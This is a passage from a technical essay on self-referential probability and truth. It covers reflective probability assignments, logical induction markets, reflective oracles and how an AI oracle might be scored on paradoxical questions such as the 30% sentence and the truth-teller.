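The AI researcher Abram Demski raised a doubt about the one-way arrow in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. The T-schema combines two principles: if A, then "A" is true, and if "A" is true, then A. Many theories of truth keep only one. Those that keep the first tend to have gluts, meaning they count too many sentences as true, sometimes both a sentence and its negation. Those that keep the second tend to have gaps, where neither a sentence nor its negation counts as true. The reflection principle goes from a fact about ℙ to a sentence that ℙ accepts, so it looked to Demski like a glut theory. Such a theory is informative only if some form of the converse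 also holds. Otherwise, he asked, what prevents ℙ from satisfying the principle trivially by giving probability 1 to every statement about P?

Christiano replied that coherence prevents this, because P(⌜A⌝) stands for a single number and ℙ cannot give probability 1 both to its being above a and to its being below a. He added that the contrapositive is the converse Demski was asking for, with ≤ in place of <. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* he explains that the system can make arbitrarily precise statements about its probabilities but not exact ones. It can place a value within 0.00001 of 70% but cannot state that it is exactly 70%. He regarded this as a modest limitation and remarked that he never relies on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers when programming either.

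Demski accepted the point and proposed a more symmetrical principle, that if ℙ assigns probability 1 to "P(⌜A⌝) is strictly between x and y", then ℙ(A) is strictly between x and y. Christiano answered that ℙ(A) might also equal x or y. The sentence K is an example, since ℙ assigns probability 1 to "P(⌜K⌝) is strictly between 0.5 and 1", although ℙ(K) is 1. They agreed that the theory has a glut, but an infinitesimal one. ℙ accepts slightly too many statements with > and slightly too few with ≥, which lets them fit together without contradiction.

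Demski later used infinitesimals himself in *Infinitesimally False*, which he co-wrote. The essay starts from a logic with a continuous range of truth values, in which the liar gets one half. Hartry Field had considered this logic and rejected it, because Greg Restall showed in 1994 that it has problems once sentences can generalize over infinitely many others. The essay proposes to avoid Restall's argument with truth values infinitely close to 1. These are degrees of truth rather than probabilities, but the approach has a similar limitation. The language can only have operators whose output changes continuously, so it cannot express "has truth value exactly 0".

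### An objective for an oracle

Suppose the designers fix a reflective ℙ, ask the oracle to report a probability r for φ, and score the report as 1 − |r − ℙ(φ)|. Every report on every question in L′ then has exactly one score, and the best report is ℙ(φ). On the 30% sentence, a report of 0.3 scores 1, while 0 scores 0.7 and 1 scores 0.3. A proper scoring rule applied to the truth value of φ, instead of to ℙ(φ), would score reports on this sentence differently.

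The auditor's question also has an answer. Suppose the week's log holds twelve "yes" answers, and the auditor counts a "yes" as wrong if ℙ gives the statement a probability below one half. Six of the statements have probability 1 and six have probability 0. The auditor asks whether most of the thirteen statements, including the one in this question, have a probability below one half. Because the first twelve are evenly split, the thirteenth statement is true if and only if its own probability is below one half, so the correct report is 0.5. If nine of the twelve had probability 1, the correct report would be 0. A reader who sees only the 0.5 cannot tell whether it answers a question like this one or forecasts the toss of a fair coin.

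The objective does not determine a single correct answer, because the designers' choice of ℙ decides whether the oracle should report 0, 0.3 or 1 on the truth-teller. The choice also affects ordinary questions, whereas all the fixed points in Kripke's theory agree on arithmetic. ℙ has to match only what T can prove or refute, so if T does not settle whether some program halts, ℙ can give 0.4 to its halting when in fact it runs forever. In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors acknowledged that ℙ gives some probability to the claim that its own axioms are inconsistent. A grader using that ℙ would mark down an oracle that correctly gave the claim 0.

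The designers could avoid this by choosing a T that includes every truth of arithmetic, since the existence proof requires only that T be consistent. But a grader could not use the result. As *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) explains, Tarski's theorem implies that a probability function that settles arithmetic correctly cannot be defined in arithmetic. Even if T contains only the usual axioms, no program that always gives an answer can put every theorem of arithmetic above one half and every refutable sentence below it, and a reflective ℙ has to do more than that. So the objective also fails the test of computability, at least if the grader needs exact values.

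Throughout this section, "you" in the 30% sentence refers to ℙ. A user would more likely mean the oracle and the number it prints. There can be no infinitesimal doubt about the value of a printed number, so on that reading the oracle still cannot report the sentence's probability accurately.

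## Limits of the reflection principle, and logical induction as a computable version

A reflective ℙ exists, but no program can calculate its values, even roughly. A program that calculated them to within 0.1 could put every theorem of T above one half and every refutable sentence below it, which no program can do. To prove this, we again use the diagonal lemma, which gives a sentence equivalent to "The program puts this sentence below one half". T can verify the program's run step by step, so T proves the sentence if the program puts it below one half and refutes it otherwise.

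This argument assumes only that ℙ is coherent and agrees with T, so it applies to every coherent assignment, reflective or not. A forum post, *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, makes a stronger claim: any computable distribution gives consistent outcomes a total probability of zero. Its author does not find this alarming, since nobody can recognize all the consequences of their own beliefs. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* suggests trying probabilities over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may contradict each other.

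### Certain that a number exists, with no candidates

The logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that the probability of "some number has this property" should be the limit of the probabilities that one of the first few numbers has it:

ℙ(∃x φ(x)) = lim ℙ(φ(0) or φ(1) or … or φ(n)) as n grows.

Campbell-Moore points out that the construction by Christiano and his colleagues fails this condition, since for some property φ the left side is 1 and every term on the right is 0.

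The sentence K from the last section, which is equivalent to P(⌜K⌝) < 1 and has probability 1, is an example. Let φ(n) be "P(⌜K⌝) is below 1 − 1/n", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Any number below 1 is also below 1 − 1/n for some n, so K implies that φ(n) holds for some n. ℙ therefore assigns probability 1 to the claim that such an n exists. But ℙ also assigns probability 1 to P(⌜K⌝) being above 0.999, so φ(1000) has probability 0. If φ(n) held for any smaller n, φ(1000) would hold too, so the claim that φ(n) holds for some n up to 1000 also has probability 0. The same argument works with a trillion in place of 1000.

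An oracle scored against ℙ would have to answer 100% when asked whether such a number exists, and 0% when asked whether one exists below any specific limit the user names.

### The button nobody presses

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a related failure, the procrastination paradox, in which an agent can put off an important task forever because it reasons incorrectly about its own future versions. A forum post, *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, gives a version with an infinite sequence of agents and a button that at least one of them should press. Agent i presses the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1, and otherwise doesn't. According to the post, Christiano's logic fails this test.

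To see why, let Bᵢ be "Agent i or a later agent presses the button", and let the agents get their probabilities from ℙ.

1. Suppose ℙ(Bᵢ) < 1. Since Bᵢ₊₁ implies Bᵢ, ℙ(Bᵢ₊₁) < 1 as well.
2. By reflection, ℙ gives probability 1 to "P(⌜Bᵢ₊₁⌝) < 1". This is agent i's condition for pressing the button, so ℙ gives 1 to Bᵢ, which contradicts the supposition.
3. Hence ℙ(Bᵢ) = 1 for every i. Every agent sees that a later press is certain, and nobody presses the button.

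So ℙ assigns probability 1 to a false statement, and an oracle scored against ℙ would get the maximum score for repeating that statement to each agent in turn.

One reader of the post doubted that this matters, because the problem disappears if the row is finite. The last agent has no successor and presses the button, so the earlier agents were right to leave it alone. The reply was that even in an infinite row, a person can see at once that the only way to be sure the button gets pressed is to press it now, and a theory of reasoning should be able to capture that. Fallenstein suggested considering only goals for which very late actions make little difference. An oracle's designers could reasonably agree that the problem doesn't matter if all their questions have deadlines.

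### Why ℙ cannot believe its own principle

Any coherent ℙ that satisfies the reflection principle gives probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies the principle. This claim is the sentence R, "P is coherent, and for all φ, a and b, if a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b, then P gives probability 1 to 'a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b'".

1. Work inside T and assume R. If P(⌜K⌝) < 1, then by R, P gives probability 1 to "P(⌜K⌝) < 1". That sentence is equivalent to K, and P is coherent, so P(⌜K⌝) = 1. This is a contradiction.
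2. So T proves that if R holds, P(⌜K⌝) = 1, which makes K false.
3. ℙ respects the theorems of T, so ℙ(R) is at most ℙ(not K).
4. ℙ(K) = 1, so ℙ(not K) = 0, and ℙ(R) = 0.

If R had any positive probability, one could condition ℙ on R, keeping only the models in which R is true, and obtain an assignment that trusts the principle. But R has probability 0, so conditioning on it is undefined.

ℙ can be certain of the first half of R, that P is coherent. The existence proof still works if we keep only assignments that are certain of P's coherence, because the model that interprets P as ℙ makes that claim true whenever ℙ is coherent. The same argument fails for the whole of R, because that model makes R true only if ℙ satisfies the reflection principle, and most of the assignments in the proof do not.

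ℙ also assigns probability 1 to each individual instance of the principle if we allow a margin. For any sentence φ and any ε > 0, ℙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that if a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b, then P assigns a probability above 1 − ε to "a − ε < P(⌜φ⌝) < b + ε". If ℙ assigns the "if" part a positive probability, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b, so ℙ(φ) is strictly inside the wider interval. Applying reflection twice then gives the result.

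### Which axioms can live together

One can also write down rules for a probability predicate Pr and check whether they conflict, instead of constructing an assignment. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* does this with ordinary two-valued logic. Its basic system requires probabilities to add up in the usual way for finite combinations of sentences. It also has the rule of Necessitation, which lets one conclude that Pr(A) = 1 once the system has proved A. The table shows the effect of adding further principles.

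| Principle | Result of adding it |
|---|---|
| If Pr(A) = 1, then A | Contradiction |
| If Pr(A) = 1, then Pr(Pr(A) = 1) = 1 | Contradiction |
| If Pr(A) < 1, then Pr(Pr(A) < 1) = 1 | Contradiction |
| If Pr(Pr(A) = 1) = 1, then Pr(A) = 1 | Consistent |
| Every sentence the system can prove has probability 1 | Contradiction |
| Given that Pr(A) = a, the probability of A is a | Contradiction |
| The Gaifman condition | Consistent, but unsound |

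The fifth row is odd because it only states in general what Necessitation already does case by case. The principle in the next row conflicts with Necessitation, as K shows, although it looks harmless too and Bas van Fraassen, who also devised supervaluation, called it "I should think, uncontroversial". If "Pr(K) = 1" has a nonzero probability, the principle gives K probability 1 on the condition that Pr(K) = 1. But K is false under that condition, so its probability there should be 0. Therefore "Pr(K) = 1" has probability 0. It is equivalent to "not K", so K has probability 1. This proves that Pr(K) = 1, so Necessitation gives "Pr(K) = 1" probability 1, which contradicts the earlier result that its probability is 0.

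Adding the Gaifman condition produces a system that is consistent and correct about ordinary mathematics. But the system proves that some number has a certain property while disproving it for 0, 1, 2 and every other particular number. The paper describes this as almost as bad as a contradiction and recommends the basic system, which has an interpretation in the ordinary numbers. For an oracle, the basic system is more of a safety check than an objective, because it excludes some combinations of reports but does not determine what to report on the 30% sentence.

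### Sentences as shares

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) drops the requirement that probabilities be coherent from the start. Its algorithm, a logical inductor, computes a new probability assignment every day (ℙ₁, ℙ₂, ℙ₃ and so on), and these assignments become coherent only in the limit.

"Logical Induction" treats each sentence φ as a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and ℙₙ(φ) as the price of that share on day n. Meanwhile, a slow process lists proven theorems. By day n, for instance, it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Traders buy and sell shares at the day's prices, which should be good enough that no trader can get rich by exploiting errors in them.

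To value a trader's holdings on day n, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the proofs listed so far. Many of these "worlds" contain contradictions that nobody has found yet, so they resemble the impossible worlds mentioned above. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all the worlds still allowed on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

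Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the proof appears, each share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit, having risked only the money spent before then. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. After the proof of "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

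*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why this second kind of profit matters. If shares paid out only when a proof appeared, their prices would measure provability, and shares in an unprovable sentence would be worthless. Valuing holdings in all the remaining worlds lets such shares have prices above zero and pushes the prices of A and "not A" to add up to 1.

The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the market. A trader is efficient if a program can compute the trader's strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some power of n.

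### How the market finds its prices

A trader's order can depend on today's prices, and the prices have to take the orders into account. This circularity becomes a problem when a sentence is about its own price. Let χ be "The price of χ is below 50 cents". A trader who buys χ below 50 cents and sells it otherwise makes money at any price.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to vary continuously with prices, which in effect means that traders see prices only to finite precision. A trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then order nothing at some price in between. Continuity plays the same role here as the vertical part of the graph in the last section, which joined the two horizontal lines.

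The market then adjusts each price by adding the number of shares ordered and cutting the result off at 0 and 1. If a trader orders 0.5 − x shares of χ at price x, with negative numbers meaning sales, this rule moves every price to 0.5 and leaves it there. With many sentences, the rule is a continuous map from a cube to itself, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that it leaves unchanged. At these prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot make money.

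A program can't always write down such prices exactly, but it can search through fractions until it finds prices at which the trader's order for day n earns at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The trader's total gain then stays below $1.

The algorithm combines all efficient traders into a single firm, adding one from a list each day. It stops each trader from losing more than a fixed budget and gives smaller weights to later traders and larger budgets. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm could too. The algorithm sets prices that the firm can't exploit, so no efficient trader can exploit them either.

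### A sentence about today's price

An inductor learns facts about its own prices. The introspection theorem covers any sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can write out efficiently, with bounds aₙ and bₙ computed in a similar way and any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to 0. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

- if ℙₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then ℙₙ("aₙ < ℙₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
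- if ℙₙ(φₙ) is below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, then ℙₙ("aₙ < ℙₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

If a sentence's probability lies strictly between two bounds, the reflection principle assigns probability 1 to the claim that it lies between them. If the sentence's probability lies strictly outside the bounds, that claim gets probability 0. The introspection theorem is weaker because it allows some error in the probability assigned to the claim and gives no guarantee when the price is within δₙ of a bound.

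The paradoxical sentences sit exactly on a bound. For a fraction p between 0 and 1, let χₙ be equivalent to "ℙₙ(χₙ) < p", so that χₙ is about its own price on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that

lim ℙₙ(χₙ) = p as n grows.

Suppose p = 0.8 and the price of χₙ on day n were below 79 cents for infinitely many n. Those sentences would all be true, so a trader could repeatedly pay less than 79 cents for shares that turn out to be worth $1. If the price were above 81 cents infinitely often, the trader could sell shares that turn out to be worthless. To limit its risk, it waits for each trade to settle before making the next. Since no efficient trader exploits the market, the price can leave the range from 79 to 81 cents only finitely often, and the same holds for any narrower range around 80.

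The sentence χ₁₀₀₀ is an example, assuming that the market has learned the pattern by day 1000 and that the price that day is 0.8001.

| When | Price of χ₁₀₀₀ | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Day 900 | About 0.8 | Today's price matches the expected later price, which is about 0.8 |
| Day 1000 | 0.8001 | Traders cannot tell which side of 0.8 the price will fall on |
| After the proofs catch up | Close to 0 | The price on day 1000 was not below 0.8, so χ₁₀₀₀ is false |

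If the price on day 1000 had been 0.7999, the last entry would be close to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 tomorrow morning, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. Becoming confident in the claim makes it false and doubting it makes it true, so your probability moves towards 80% until you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will show.

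In the reflective ℙ, the doubt about such a sentence concerned an infinitesimal difference between numbers. Here it concerns the outcome of a long computation that a patient person could run. The price is therefore a number that an oracle could print. Any single forecast of 0.8 still misses by 0.2 if the sentence is true and by 0.8 if it is false. But over many days, the share of true sentences among χ₁, χ₂, … repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 0.8, and no efficient method can find a bias in the prices.

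An inductor also has a limited form of trust in its later prices. Conditional on its later price for φ being above p, its current price for φ is roughly p or more. This resembles van Fraassen's principle, but the condition is a soft threshold on the later price instead of an exact value. For the sentence "My price on a certain later day will be below 0.5", the inductor gives a probability near 0 conditional on the later price being exactly 0.5, but about one half conditional on the later price being extremely close to 0.5.

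### What the oracle can answer on a given day

On any day, the inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues construct has a finite table of sentences and prices. Sentences missing from the table have price 0 by default, so an oracle that reads from it should decline questions about them instead of reporting 0%. A question about the oracle's own price also has to name the day, as in "Is your price for this sentence on day 1000 below 0.8?", because "today's price" refers to a different price each day.

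Suppose an auditor asks every week whether most of thirteen statements have a price below one half that day, where the thirteenth is the statement the auditor is asking about. If the other twelve split evenly every week, the price of the auditor's statement tends to 0.5. Once a proof has settled an earlier week's question, the auditor can return to it and get an answer close to 0 or 1, which the reflective ℙ never provides.

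The theorems give no way to compute how long it takes for the price of a provable sentence to get close to 1. Suppose a program could name, for each sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is provable. One could then search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for a margin ε and a day after the one named for it on which the price is 1 − ε or less. If φ is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the price settles below 1 and only the second succeeds. The two searches would therefore decide for every sentence whether it is provable, which no program can do.

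The Gaifman condition fails here too. An inductor based on arithmetic becomes confident that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction within a million symbols, or within any other length that a program can compute, but its probability that arithmetic is consistent stays strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this because no method with computable approximations can both be coherent in the limit and meet the condition.

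To get a computable objective, one could fix a logical inductor and a day n, then score reports on φ against ℙₙ(φ) instead of ℙ(φ). The best report is then ℙₙ(φ), the inductor's price for φ on day n, and a computer can calculate the score in finite time, which was impossible with a reflective ℙ. The calculation would take extremely long because the algorithm finds prices by brute-force search, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical.

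A worse problem is that the market's prices on day n may be wrong about ordinary mathematics, so an oracle that has found a proof not yet reflected in those prices would lose points for reporting the result. Using prices from a much later day reduces this problem, but by then the price of χₙ has moved to 0 or 1, and the best report on it is no longer 0.8.

The choice of inductor matters as well. Let ηₙ be the truth-teller "The price of ηₙ on day n is above 0.3". If its price were often between 0.31 and 0.99, traders could profit by buying, and if it were often between 0.01 and 0.29, they could profit by selling. So in the long run the price must stay close to 0, 0.3 or 1, but the criterion does not determine which. That can depend on arbitrary details, such as the order in which the algorithm lists its traders and tries out fractions.

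## Questions about what the oracle will say: reflective oracles

The prices in a logical inductor's market approach the right value over many days, but someone who asks an oracle "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" expects a "yes" or "no" right away, and either answer would be wrong. Rephrasing the question to avoid "your answer" doesn't help, because a question about an ordinary computer program can create the same problem.

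### Why no fixed answer works

Let A be an oracle that answers every question with "yes" or "no" and always gives the same answer to the same question. Let D be a contrary program like the one in the first section, which follows these steps:

1. Ask A, "Will D print 1?"
2. If A answers "yes", print 0.
3. If A answers "no", print 1.

Either way A is wrong, and anyone can confirm this by running D. D has to contain a question about itself, which is possible because Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own description, much as the diagonal lemma guarantees self-reference for sentences. A person can also do what D does, by reading the oracle's answer and doing the opposite.

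Turing's proof about halting uses the same construction, with a program that runs forever if A predicts that it will halt and halts if A predicts that it won't. Turing's program has to run A's code, so his proof rules out only an A that is itself a program. D only consults A, so A can have any amount of computing power and still be wrong. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) similarly note in *Reflective Oracles* that a device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs cannot in general predict programs that have access to the device.

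### The truthful god

In 1996 the logician George Boolos published what he called the hardest logic puzzle ever. A visitor meets three gods named True, False and Random, and has to find out who is who by asking three yes-or-no questions, each put to one god. True always speaks truly, False always speaks falsely, and Random answers truly or falsely at random. The gods understand English but answer "da" or "ja", and the visitor doesn't know which of these means yes.

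Rabern and Rabern (2008), in *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever*, noticed that the puzzle doesn't restrict what the visitor may ask. The visitor can ask a god, "Will you answer this question with the word for 'no' in your language?" True cannot answer truthfully, and since the gods are infallible, True's head explodes. If "yes" replaces "no" in the question, False cannot lie, and False's head explodes instead.

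An explosion is also a third possible response. Three gods can stand in six orders, and two yes-or-no answers can distinguish only four, but with explosions two questions are enough for Boolos's puzzle. Rabern and Rabern first explain this with a simpler version, in which all three gods tell the truth in English and are called Zephyr, Eurus and Aeolus. The visitor asks god A whether either B is Eurus, or B is Zephyr and A is going to answer "no". If B is Eurus, A says "yes". If B is Aeolus, A says "no". If B is Zephyr, the statement is true exactly if A answers "no", so A's head explodes. A second question, put to B, settles the other two names. This method fails for a harder version from 2010, which needs three questions, as Wheeler and Barahona show in *Why the hardest logic puzzle ever cannot be solved*.

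A user could exploit an oracle's silence in the same way. Suppose an oracle stays silent only when "yes" and "no" would both be wrong, and the user asks, "Is the reactor safe, and will your answer to this question be 'no'?" If the reactor is unsafe, the correct answer is "no". If it is safe, neither answer is correct, so the oracle says nothing. A user who knows the rule learns from the silence that the reactor is safe.

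Boolos had a coin decide whether Random speaks truly or falsely. Rabern and Rabern point out that this Random always says no when asked "Are you going to answer this question with a lie?" If the coin makes him truthful, he is not going to lie, so he says no. If it makes him lie, the true answer is yes, so he still says no. They changed the rule so that the coin picks the word he says. This version of Random can respond to the question that destroys True, because his answer doesn't depend on the truth.

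### An oracle that may flip a coin

A reflective oracle answers like True wherever it can and like the modified Random in a few borderline cases. It is a mathematical object, O, that programs can consult. The programs can also flip coins, with any fraction as the chance of heads. A query to O consists of a program M and a threshold p, and means "Is the probability that M outputs 1 above p?" M may itself consult O. Fallenstein and colleagues call O reflective if it follows three rules for every M that finishes with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1:

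- If M's probability of outputting 1 is above p, O replies 1.
- If that probability is below p, O replies 0.
- If it is exactly p, O may reply either way, with any probabilities.

O makes a fresh random choice for each reply, even when a program repeats a query.

Let M be a version of D that sends O the query (M, p) and outputs the opposite of the reply. If O replies 1 with probability x, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

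- Suppose 1 − x is above p. Then O must reply 1, so x = 1 and M outputs 1 with probability 0, which is not above p.
- Suppose 1 − x is below p. Then O must reply 0, so x = 0 and M outputs 1 with probability 1, which is not below p.

So 1 − x = p, and O replies 1 with probability 1 − p. If p is 1/2, O flips a fair coin. If p is 0.3, O replies 1 in 70% of cases and M outputs 1 in the other 30%.

O can still answer consistently if M consults it more often. Suppose M makes the query three times and outputs the opposite of the majority. The probability that most replies are 1 is 3x² − 2x³, and this must equal 1 − p. For p = 1/2 the answer is still x = 1/2, and for p = 0.3 it is about 0.64.

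A program that outputs O's reply unchanged is the counterpart of a truth-teller. At p = 1/2, the values 0, 1/2 and 1 for x all satisfy the rules, and x can differ between reflective oracles.

The third rule gives up some accuracy. When p is 1/2, the contrary program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is not above 1/2, so the strictly correct reply is always 0. But if O always replied 0, M would always output 1 and the reply would be wrong. The reflection principle needed a similar tolerance at the ends of an interval, which left doubt about infinitesimal differences. Here the probabilities are ordinary, and anyone with access to O could run M a thousand times and expect it to output 1 about 500 times.

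### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist by a method similar to the one for the reflective ℙ. They imagine two tables. One lists, for each query, the probability that O replies 1. The other lists, for each program, the probability that it outputs 1. Each table is then updated from the current pair:

- For a query (M, p), the new entry is 1 if the program table puts M above p and 0 if it puts M below p. If M is exactly at p, any entry will do.
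- For a program, the new entry depends on its next step. If the program stops, the entry is 1 or 0 according to its output. If it takes an ordinary step, the entry is that of the program in its next state. If it flips a coin or consults O, the entry is the average of the entries for the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

A pair of tables that counts as an update of itself describes a reflective oracle, and Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a pair exists.

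The theorem doesn't produce the tables, but Fallenstein and colleagues give a more practical method for a finite collection of queries whose programs consult O only about queries in the collection and only a limited number of times. They turn the collection into a game in which one player for each query (M, p) chooses between 0 and 1. Choosing 0 gives a payoff of p, and choosing 1 gives an expected payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1, so the player prefers 1 exactly when that probability is above p. Additional players supply independent copies of the reply for the programs to use. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, so any algorithm that finds an equilibrium also finds suitable replies. The game for the contrary program needs three players.

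Reflective oracles also produce equilibria in games. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs with access to each other's code cannot both predict each other, because the first would always match the second and the second would always choose the opposite of the first. They can instead consult a reflective oracle O. The first player shows heads if O replies that the second is more likely than not to show heads, and the second shows heads if O replies that the first is more likely than not to show tails. The only consistent outcome is that each shows heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who use a reflective oracle to choose their best action always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every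 Nash equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle.

### What it takes to compute one

No program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose some program could calculate O's reply probabilities to any desired accuracy. Let T be a program that calculates, to within 1/3, the probability that O replies 1 to the query (T, 1/2), then outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Because T calculates this probability instead of consulting O, it always outputs the same thing. O must therefore always give the same reply to this query, and an accuracy of 1/3 is enough to tell which. But T outputs 0 if that reply is 1 and outputs 1 if it is 0, so O is wrong about T.

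Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use an argument of this kind to show that reflective oracles cannot solve the halting problem in general, and they note that reflective oracles are not computable, by a similar argument. They also prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. A program can produce an endless series of guesses for each of the oracle's probabilities that converges to the right value, but nobody can tell at a given moment how close the latest guess is.

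The program works through the queries in a list. At stage k it considers sets of possible probabilities for the first k replies, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs each of the programs in these queries for k steps and rejects any set that already breaks the rules. It tries to extend a surviving set to stage k + 1, and goes back to try another if no extension survives. A reflective oracle exists, so its rounded probabilities survive at every stage and the search never runs out of options. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the program changes its choice there only finitely often.

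A machine that could solve the halting problem could therefore compute this particular oracle, though it could not compute Kripke's least fixed point. This is partly because the definition leaves O some freedom over programs that might never finish. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.4, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. O may then treat M's probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0.4 to 0.7. Now let M run another program and output 1 if that program halts. O must reply 1 to the query (M, 1/2) if the program halts, and may reply either way if it doesn't. So a reply of 0 shows that the program never halts, but a reply of 1 leaves open whether it does.

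### Games, self-prediction and sequences

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends reflective oracles from programs that output 0 or 1 to programs that output symbols from any finite set. For each symbol, the oracle compares the probability that program M outputs it with a threshold, and the probabilities implied by its replies must add up to 1. Symbols can also have types, such as moves and observations. A separate oracle for each type would not work, because each would have to answer questions about programs that consult the others.

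Wyeth and colleagues use these oracles to study players who learn about each other. The players' initial beliefs cover every computable strategy, along with the best responses of other players who reason in the same way. In a repeated game with known rules, such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium. They also do so in an unknown game if they use Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting on it for a while. The result depends on all the players consulting the same oracle, an assumption Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They think it is more reasonable for an agent that predicts its own behaviour, as an AI oracle must when someone asks about its next reply.

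*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on such self-prediction. Its agents forecast their own actions together with everything else, so an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. For example, two identical copies can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would do better by defecting if the other's choice were independent. The paper also introduces an alternative oracle that answers questions about one particular predictor's forecasts, such as whether the predictor gives more than probability p to the next bit being 1. Unlike a reflective oracle, this oracle doesn't arbitrarily reassign the probability that a program never finishes. However, programs may consult it only a limited number of times, agents using it plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, and it works with only one choice of initial beliefs.

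Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that combines the forecasts of all programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. In *Forum Digest*, jessicata (2015) explains that it can predict the bits that a computable environment produces, but that the environment might contain the predictor. Because the predictor is not computable, such an environment can fall outside its hypotheses. If the hypotheses are programs that consult a reflective oracle, the predictor can be one of them.

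*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that the reflective version of Solomonoff induction can learn a pattern that covers only part of a sequence. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern, because someone can use its forecasts to choose the odd bits. The reflective version's probability for the correct even bit tends to 1. Kusum also constructs a reflective predictor whose forecasts can be used to compute every hypothesis in its class.

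Kusum also shows that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, even one chosen to defeat it. In the long run, its forecasts within any given range match the average outcome for those bits, provided it keeps making forecasts in that range. This applies to a daily version of the 30% statement, in which each bit is 1 exactly if its forecast was below 30%. Forecasts that kept landing at least some fixed distance above or below 30% would be too high or too low on average, so the forecasts approach 30%, much as a logical inductor's prices do.

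### What a coin flip does not repair

One could turn this into an objective by letting the programs consult the AI oracle itself and scoring a reply 1 if the three rules allow it and 0 otherwise. On the contrary program with p = 1/2, an oracle that replies 1 exactly half the time always scores 1, because both replies are allowed. If it replies 1 51% of the time, M's probability of outputting 1 falls to 49%, so only a reply of 0 is allowed, and the oracle's average score drops to 0.49. Once the oracle's probabilities are fixed, every reply has one score and at least one reply scores 1. But two replies can both be correct, and a grader can work out the probabilities only in special cases, such as the finite collections described above.

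The replies are also correct only as claims about probabilities. Suppose the week's log holds six "yes" answers and six "no" answers, and the auditor asks, "Will most of this week's thirteen answers be 'no'?" If the oracle says "yes", only six of the thirteen are "no", and if it says "no", seven are, so either answer is wrong, even if the oracle picks it by flipping a coin. The auditor could ask instead, "Is the probability that most of this week's thirteen answers will be 'no' above 50%?" If the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the probability is exactly 50%, so the rules allow either reply. But the auditor can't tell this random reply from a confident one.

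The coin also has to be unpredictable. Computers often produce "random" numbers with a generator whose output depends entirely on its starting state. If the oracle uses one, a program with access to that state and the oracle's code can calculate the answer in advance and do the opposite, so the proof about A and D applies again.

Reflective oracles also answer only questions about programs. To ask one whether a minister misled parliament, someone would first have to write a program whose output settles the matter. No program can do this for questions about truth in general, even with the oracle's help. Arithmetic can define a limit-computable reflective oracle and the probable outputs of programs that consult it, but by Tarski's theorem it cannot define which arithmetical sentences are true. The contrary program resembles the liar question, whose score x had to satisfy x = 1 − x. However,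 the program's 1/2 is how often it gives a particular output, which anyone can count, and the liar question has no output.

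## What scoring rules reward on self-referential questions

A reflective oracle's probabilities come from a proof that suitable values exist. People who want good probabilities from a forecaster usually use the simpler method of waiting for the outcome and scoring each report by how close it came. An oracle's designers could do the same, and their grader would need only the reported number and the outcome.

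### Why honesty pays when the report changes nothing

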